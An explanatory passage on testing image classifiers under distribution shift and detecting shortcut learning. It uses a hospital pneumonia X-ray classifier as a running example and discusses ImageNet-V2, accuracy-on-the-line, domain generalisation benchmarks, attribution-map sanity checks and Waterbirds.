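Removing a suspicious input is another way to add a requirement, and it may not reduce accuracy. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney-injury model without the time of day, it did just as well on the standard test. However, they could still recover the time of day from the model's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other inputs, such as the pattern of blood tests, contained the same information.

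## Testing on data from a different setting

By retraining, the hospital's team can see how much its classifiers differ. How well any of them would work at a second hospital depends on what is different there. The best test would use a large labelled sample from that hospital. Until the team has one, it can test its classifiers on other data that differ from the training data in ways the team expects at the second hospital. Researchers have built many such datasets, mostly from ordinary photographs, and have studied how well results on data like the training data predict results on them.

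### From a requirement to a test

The team should start by writing down what the classifier must do, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contract. The contract has to be specific enough for a test to refute it. For example, "The classifier should be right for at least 87% of X-rays from portable machines" is specific enough, but "The classifier should be robust" is too vague.

It helps to ask why the new data would differ. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts distribution shifts by cause. With selection bias, the training data don't represent the cases in use, for example because the first hospital treats no children. With spurious correlation, a feature is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but not elsewhere. This could happen if the first hospital uses its portable machine mainly for the sickest patients. The third cause is label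 shift. Each possible cause suggests a requirement to test.

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some characteristic and compares accuracy between the groups, as D'Amour and colleagues did with skin types. It can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the overall accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 test X-rays come from children, a classifier could be right for only 70% of the children and still be right for 90% of all patients. The groups are often small, though, which makes their results less precise. An accuracy of 70% on 50 children has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

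A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specified way, such as photographs from a different retinal camera. It shows how much average accuracy changes under that shift, but usually not why.

A contrastive test changes a detail of the input that shouldn't affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues looked for gender stereotypes by having language models score how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The hospital's team could erase the lettering in the corner of each X-ray and count how many answers change. The team wouldn't need diagnoses for this test, because it only has to know that the answers should stay the same. But a classifier that labels every image "no pneumonia" would pass, and the erasure may leave traces that affect the output.

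### Four sources of shifted data

Most shifted test sets come from one of four methods, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

| Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Software adds blur, noise, snow and other corruptions | The photos and their labels |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photos, chosen by new workers | The website, the period, the classes and the instructions |
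| ObjectNet | Volunteers and paid workers photograph objects in varied settings and positions | The object classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet |
| WILDS | The hospital, camera, region or year | The task and the set of possible labels |

Artificial corruption gives the clearest comparison, since any change in accuracy must come from the corruption. The choice of corruption matters a lot. At the strongest setting, D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models averaged 60.7% accuracy on brightened photos and 9.1% on low-contrast ones, compared with 75.9% on the originals. Such corruptions are useful to the hospital only if they resemble the changes its scanners introduce.

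The same models averaged 25.9% on ObjectNet. A larger network, first trained on 300 million other photos, scored 52.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 86.2% on ImageNet. Scores on the two datasets are not fully comparable, because ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's classes.

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes several of them. In FMoW, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they perform worst. iWildCam tests animal recognition on photos from camera traps that contributed no training data. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue from a hospital that is not represented in the training data.

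Data from a different setting provides the most realistic test, but many things change at once, so a drop in accuracy is hard to explain. The new cases may also be harder for any model. Training another model on data from the new setting can show whether they are. If that model also gets only 82% there, the original model's score of 82% may not be a failure to generalise.

### Remaking ImageNet's test set

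Data can shift considerably even when researchers faithfully try to repeat a dataset's collection procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected photos from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, choosing photos uploaded in a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photos and asked them to select the ones containing a given object, using instructions close to the original ones. They then used these selections to build a new test set of 10,000 photos.

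Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on this set, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. But the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both ImageNet test sets, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, ranked 64th on both.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts. With $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, and $P$ and $Q$ for the distributions behind them, the difference in measured error is

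$$\hat R_S-\hat R_{S'}=(\hat R_S-R_P)+(R_P-R_Q)+(R_Q-\hat R_{S'})$$

The last part, sampling error, is at most about one point for 10,000 photos. The first part is the effect of reusing the old test set. Researchers had tuned their models on it for years, which could have caused overfitting. But newer models, which came after more rounds of tuning, lost less accuracy on the new photos than older ones did, and overfitting should have had the opposite effect. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.69. These results don't exclude an effect that lowers every model's score equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but they make the middle part, a difference between the distributions, the most likely explanation.

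The difference seems to come from how workers' choices were used to select the photos. On average, 71% of the workers shown a photo from the original test set had selected it. For the main new set, Recht and colleagues matched the original selection rates and got an average of 73%. They built a second set from photos with a rate of at least 70%, which averaged 85%, and a third from the most-selected photos, which averaged 93%. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. The photos in all three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool.

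*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces part of the drop to the matching itself. Each photo's selection rate was estimated from a limited number of workers, and the true rate that an estimate implies depends on the pool the photo came from. Suppose 7 of 10 workers select a photo. In a fresh pool where photos with a true rate of 50% are three times as common as those with 70%, the photo's expected true rate is 59%. ImageNet's creators had already removed most photos with low rates. If photos with a true rate of 90% are three times as common there as those with 70%, the same result gives an expected true rate of 78%. Matching the measured rates would therefore have given the new set less recognisable photos than ImageNet's.

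How much this explains depends on the size of the hidden gap. Across Recht and colleagues' three sets, accuracy rose by roughly 0.7 points for each percentage point of selection rate, so a gap of five percentage points would account for three or four of the 11.8 points. This estimate is rough because the selection rates also contain measurement error.

The same thing could easily happen with X-rays. If one hospital leaves out images on which two radiologists disagreed and another keeps them, the second hospital's test will be harder even if the patients and scanners are identical.

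### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking suggested that accuracy on familiar data might predict accuracy on shifted data quite precisely. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They trained a varied set of models on one distribution, measured each model's accuracy on both the original and the shifted test data, and fitted a straight line to the results.

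They fitted it after a probit transformation. This converts an accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point below which a share $a$ of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Raw accuracies stop at 0% and 100%, so a straight line through them must go wrong near the ends. The fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+v$$

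where $a_P$ and $a_Q$ are a model's accuracies on the original and the shifted data.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such a line might appear. Give each classifier a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, average accuracy is

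$$a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of $s$, so the accuracies on any two test sets are linear functions of each other. The model assumes a single number describes a classifier's skill, so it doesn't fit a classifier that is better at one kind of image but worse at another.

For a worked prediction, one can draw the line through just two models from the ImageNet experiment, AlexNet (56.5% on the old photos, 44.0% on the new) and the best model, PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%). This gives $u\approx0.941$ and $v\approx-0.305$. ResNet-152 got 78.3% on the old photos, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.783)\approx0.782$, so its predicted accuracy on the new ones is

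$$\Phi(0.941\times0.782-0.305)=\Phi(0.431)\approx66.7\%$$

Its actual accuracy was 67.0%.

| Model | Old photos | New photos, predicted | New photos, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Fisher vectors are an older method that doesn't use a neural network, and their 35.1% accuracy is far outside the range of the two models used to draw the line. The prediction is still only 1.2 points off. Recht and colleagues' formula for raw accuracies would give about 19%.

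The distance of a model above the line is its effective robustness, a term that Miller and colleagues take from earlier work by Taori and colleagues:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=a_Q(f)-\Phi\big(u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P(f))+v\big)$$

ResNet-152's effective robustness is 0.3 points, which is practically nothing. If a new training method produced a model that scored 78.3% on the old photos and 72% on the new ones, its effective robustness would be 5.3 points. The size of the drop alone can be misleading. AlexNet lost 12.5 points and PNASNet lost 10.7, but the trend predicts PNASNet's smaller loss because it is a more accurate model.

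In Miller and colleagues' experiments, the line explained 99.6% of the variance between 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% between 162 models on the FMoW satellite images. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or using from 1% to 80% of the training data moved it along the line. Training first on a different dataset sometimes moved models off the line, as it did on the iWildCam animal photos, but it did not do so on FMoW.

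A hospital can't base its prediction on a line fitted for another shift, because $u$ and $v$ differ between shifts. To fit its own line, it would first have to test several models on labelled X-rays from the second hospital. The line also works best for models whose accuracies are far apart. It predicts almost no difference among retrained copies with nearly equal held-out accuracy, whereas changing only the seed can change accuracy considerably on some shifted data.

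### When a better model does worse

Some shifts don't produce a line. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. This exception is worrying for the X-ray team because Camelyon17 is the example closest to their own problem.

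Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photos also weakened the relationship. The line explained only 44% of the variance when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 93% when the noise varied across the image in the same way as the photos. Miller and colleagues had predicted something like this from a proof about a simple case with normally distributed data. The proof also assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned. If the shift reverses a pattern that the models depend on, there is no reason to expect a rising line.

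Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can also do worse on shifted data, as Teney, Lin and colleagues found on several real-world datasets in 2023. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show one way this can happen in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was artificially linked to the label, and tested them on images without this link. When they also corrupted each training label with probability 0.5 and trained until the models had memorised every label, the correlation between accuracy on the two kinds of data became negative. It stayed positive with clean labels, and was weaker but still positive when the models hadn't fully memorised the noisy labels.

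Nothing relevant in an image can account for a wrong label, so a model has to use irrelevant features to memorise it. Suppose a linear classifier ends up with a weight of at least $\tau$ on each of $k$ such features (here $\tau$ is a weight, not a difficulty). Suppose also that in the new setting these features shift in a direction that lowers the classifier's score by an average of at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight. The score then falls by at least $k\tau\gamma$ on average, while the random variation in the fall grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. When $k is large enough, the classifier gives a negative label to almost every case it had correctly labelled positive.

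Adding training data doesn't help if the share of wrong labels stays the same, because the model then has more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. Chest X-ray collections also contain wrong labels, but presumably far fewer than the satellite experiment did. The result is a reason to check whether the trend holds on noisy data, but it doesn't show that the trend usually reverses.

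### Benchmarks that can't expose shortcuts

Falling lines may be possible, but benchmarks rarely show them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to flaws in the benchmarks. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs by relying on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Relying on the tubes raises accuracy on ordinary test data but lowers it on patients who haven't yet had treatment. On a test set made up of such patients, the line should therefore stop rising. If it still rises, the shift probably hasn't made the shortcut harmful, and a good score on that test isn't evidence that a model avoids the shortcut.

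Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such features, and find that most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for natural events that change the misleading correlation, such as a pandemic. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the FMoW test images come from later years but don't reverse a correlation in the training data. Text datasets have similar problems. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared shifted question-answering datasets with known shortcuts in the models, and found that the datasets vary greatly in how well they reflect a model's robustness to those shortcuts.

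The line is still useful if the hospital expects exactly the kind of shift that a benchmark contains. In that case, a rising line is good news, whatever the models rely on. But finding out whether a model uses chest tubes requires a test in which the tubes are misleading.

### A reversal inside the average

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on a new test set as a whole, yet less accurate on some groups of patients within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and checked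 the result on models not used in the search. The table shows the largest subsets for which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset had a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
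| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (photos from another collection) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife at a new location) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays, where the task was to say whether there was any abnormality, and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Both can be true if the better models gain a lot on the remaining X-rays. Suppose one model is right for 72% of the subset and 50% of the rest, and a second is right for 70% and 80%. The second model's overall accuracy is higher (72% versus 67%), although it does slightly worse on the subset, which makes up more than three quarters of the images.

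That example also shows why the 77% is less alarming than it sounds. A correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost, and the loss in the subset could be small. Better models also don't necessarily do worse on every kind of patient in the subset, because a minority of X-rays with a strong reversal can determine the trend for a large group even if most of its X-rays show no reversal.

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the reversal still appeared when the search used one family of networks and the check used another. Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that wrong labels didn't cause it, because the examples misclassified most often had a correlation near zero. That argument seems less conclusive. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model will more often give the correct diagnosis and be marked wrong, which would produce this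 kind of reversal.

The reversed X-ray subset had a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, than the full test set. If the hospital's team has several models to compare, it can look for such groups with ordinary stratified tests. When a new version of the classifier raises average accuracy, the team should check whether accuracy has fallen for any group that matters.

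### Special training methods

The field of domain generalisation has produced many training methods meant to prevent large drops in performance in new settings. They typically train on data from several sources, called domains, and try to learn what the domains have in common. One well-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. CORAL makes the statistics of the network's internal features similar across domains.

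Papers on such methods used to report steady gains over ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions, and no method consistently beat ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarises this result as showing that the earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation, not from better algorithms. If researchers tune a new method carefully but run the old one with default settings, the new one can look better even if it isn't.

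Six years later, the results are somewhat better for the special methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on PACS, where a model trains on three styles of picture and is tested on the fourth.

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
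| IRM | 83.0% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 85.2% | 76.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| SAGM | 87.5% | 80.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| GMoE | 89.9% | 83.7% | 98.9% | 76.7% | 87.3% |

The older methods still don't beat ordinary training on average, while the best newer one, GMoE, leads by 3.5 points. GMoE also changes the network so that it sends different inputs to different specialised parts, so its lead can't be credited entirely to a better training objective. When tested on sketches, it does no better than ordinary training. The problem is open enough that *FML-bench* (2026), a test for AI research agents, includes the task of improving on DomainBed's ordinary training.

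The criticism of the benchmarks complicates the DomainBed result, because methods such as IRM are meant to ignore misleading correlations and have little to offer on a test where all the correlations remain helpful. A fair trial needs a shortcut that fails in the test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) ran such trials by adding artificial shortcuts to clinical data. Special methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they did much worse than ordinary training did on data without the shortcut. Weak benchmarks therefore can't fully explain why these methods disappoint. For the hospital, ordinary training is a sensible starting point, and any special method should have to beat it after equal tuning.

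### What "unseen" means for very large training sets

All these tests depend on the shifted data being new to the model. That was easy to ensure when a team trained a network from scratch on one dataset. But many current models are first trained on an enormous collection of images and text from the web, which may include sketches, infrared wildlife photos, published medical images and perhaps even the benchmark itself.

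*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, does well on these domains without further training, possibly because its original training data included them. Salaudeen and colleagues had the same problem when they tested models of this type on their reversed subsets. The falling trends disappeared, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This doesn't necessarily show that the models are robust. Both sets may have been new to them, since they had not trained specifically on the "familiar" data, or they may have already trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

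Having the test images themselves in the training data is leakage, but having other images of the same kind is not. A model trained on thousands of other sketches is fine for a user who needs to classify sketches, but its good score on sketches isn't evidence that it can handle a kind of image that wasn't in its training data. The network with 300 million extra training photos, for instance, did much better than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet but still got nearly half of the photos wrong.

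Data is therefore "unseen" only in relation to a particular training set, which outsiders often can't inspect. A hospital has an advantage over researchers who use public benchmarks because it can test the model on its own unpublished X-rays, taken after the developer finished collecting training data, and be fairly sure that none of them were in the training set.

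## Finding out what the model relies on

Suppose the pneumonia classifier is right for 90% of patients at the first hospital and 82% at the second. Until the team knows why accuracy fell, it can't predict accuracy at a third hospital, or at the second once that hospital replaces its scanners. If the team discovered that the classifier relies on the lettering in the corner of the image, it could expect lower accuracy at hospitals that letter their X-rays differently.

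A feature like this is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting that matters. High held-out accuracy doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the held-out images contain the same lettering. Rerunning the code doesn't either, since it produces a model with the same fault.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

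Much of the 0.931 could have come from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. The counts explain why. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. When a score has only two values, its AUC is the average of these two shares:

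$$\frac{0.91+0.80}{2}\approx 0.86$$

The rule is useless within a single hospital, and the network's AUC was also much lower there, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Networks trained on just one of the hospitals did about as well on that hospital's patients (0.802 and 0.750).

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A third network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The researchers noticed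 only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the emergency department's scanners came from another manufacturer and that its images had inverted colours.

These results show that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

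| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the AUC on patients from the same hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut. The evidence that it made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the AUCs of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap considerably. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, though these intervals overlap as well. A shortcut can therefore make the internal AUC misleading even if the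 model is no worse than the alternatives.

### COVID-19 detectors and the markings beside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors by combining positive X-rays from one source with negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to see what the models had learned.

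Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negative images from the NIH collection. According to the study's 2020 preprint, a detector trained on this dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on a second dataset, from Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish data did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because its positives and negatives came from the same region.

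The gap could also have arisen because the images in scientific papers may show unusually clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

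They then examined the detectors with attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

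DeGrave and colleagues got their most direct evidence by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the detector's probability of COVID-19. The swap raised the negative image's log odds from −13.86 to −0.01, which took the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. It lowered the positive image's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, which left the probability at almost 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's by more.

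If the hospital's team erases the lettering from its own X-rays, it should run the same control with random patches and test a few hundred images, since one pair may be unusual.

Some features are hard to edit out of an image, so researchers leave out the images that contain them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this for chest tubes, which can indicate a collapsed lung. Performance fell on two public X-ray collections when the images with tubes were removed. This test is harder to interpret than a swap because it also changes the mix of patients. Patients with a tube may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see.

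### Attribution maps

Before swapping or removing a feature to test it, the team must suspect that the model relies on it. Attribution maps are meant to identify candidate features by scoring each pixel's contribution to the output and showing the scores as a heat map.

The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the model's pneumonia score for image $x$, pixel $i$ gets $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel becomes brighter. This can miss important pixels. Suppose one pixel of a marker contributes $\min(x_i,1)$ to the score and has a brightness of 2. Its gradient is 0, because making it slightly brighter or darker changes nothing, yet turning it black would lower the score by 1. A method called integrated gradients solves this by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, such as a black one, to the real image:

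$$E_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the pixel gets $2\times0.5=1$, which is exactly its contribution. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many baseline images.

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other retrains the network on shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising them. Either change removes what the network learned about how images relate to labels, so a map that reflects this knowledge should change too.

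Plain gradient maps changed. But maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model. A bird's outline seems a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird", whether or not the network used it. Maps from integrated gradients still looked like the bird after several layers had become random, but their pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

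Defenders of the failed methods argue that the weight test is flawed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues prove that it favours noise. A map of random dots explains nothing, but it would get an excellent score because it would look different every time. They also point out that if only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still ignore the same parts of the image, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred image regions in each map's order of importance, Guided BackProp identified the regions that mattered to the model better than plain gradients did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. Guided BackProp passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label.

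These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But they don't fully explain why a map would stay the same after every layer has been randomized, since no learned weights are left. The team could run the weight test on its own classifier and treat a failure as a warning about using that method for that task.

### People who don't know what to look for

Even a faithful map helps only if someone notices the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photos of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that always appeared with one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to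 the shortcut's class. They treated a model as reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

Researchers could use the maps to confirm that a model relied on a tag or stripes they already knew about, but the maps were less effective for the blurred background. When the images didn't contain the shortcut, the explanations couldn't reliably distinguish a reliant model from a normal one. Because a map can't highlight a feature that is missing from the image, the team should choose images that contain the suspected feature. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the shortcut for models that didn't use it.

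In the same study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. None of the explanations helped people detect the shortcut unless the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. Even then, only one kind helped, and only with visible shortcuts. That kind measures how much a concept named in advance, such as stripes, affects the output.

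About half of the participants had trained a model before, but they were not experts in the subject of the images. A radiologist would probably find it odd if a map highlighted the lettering on an X-ray. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Even if the maps contain the information needed to detect a shortcut, users may overlook it.

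### Groups with a high error rate

The team can also examine the model's mistakes to find features it may be relying on. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this, consists of photos of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so a model that used only the background would classify that share correctly.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on these photos in the ordinary way and then with two kinds of rebalancing. The table shows its accuracy on test photos.

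| Group | Training photos | Ordinary training | Rebalanced without group labels | Rebalanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| All test photos | | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

Overall accuracy with ordinary training is as low as 85.8% only because mismatched backgrounds are much more common in the test set than in the training set. If the test photos had the same mix of groups as the training photos, it would be about 97%, and the model would still be wrong about 43% of the waterbirds on land.

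Rebalancing is simple if every training photo has a background label, because the team can then train equally often on each group. In earlier methods for training without such labels, researchers looked for photos that the model got wrong early in training, before it had memorised them. It is hard to choose when to look, and researchers usually needed some group labels to do so.

Kumar instead blurred each training photo after training and checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer changed for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the answer changed and retrained the model with equal weight on the four resulting groups. This raised the accuracy of the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though only 169 of the 462 photos with a changed answer had a mismatched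 background.

Kumar's explanation is that the model applies one general rule to the typical photos and memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. Blurring may instead remove the details of the bird but leave the colour of the background, so the model relies on the background. In that case, the method might fail on X-rays, because blurring would erase a small marker and the answers that changed could be the ones that had relied on it. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and didn't compare the method with alternatives, so the result is promising but preliminary.

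A team that searches for failing groups must also allow for chance. If a classifier is right for 90% of patients in every group and the team checks 40 groups of 50 patients each, the worst group will typically score only about 80%. The team should therefore confirm any group it finds on new images. The search requires labels from the setting where the model will be used, because methods that estimate accuracy without labels can miss a failing group.

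### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can be extremely accurate on new cases without having learned the rule that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

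The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law, under which the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

If the transformer had learned this law, it should have been able to predict forces after seeing a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

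The comparison was somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer couldn't work out $m_1$ from the positions, whereas the simple method received it directly. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the forces were rescaled for each planet so that a planet's mass didn't matter. Vafa and colleagues also got a nonsensical formula from simulations in which the two bodies had similar masses.

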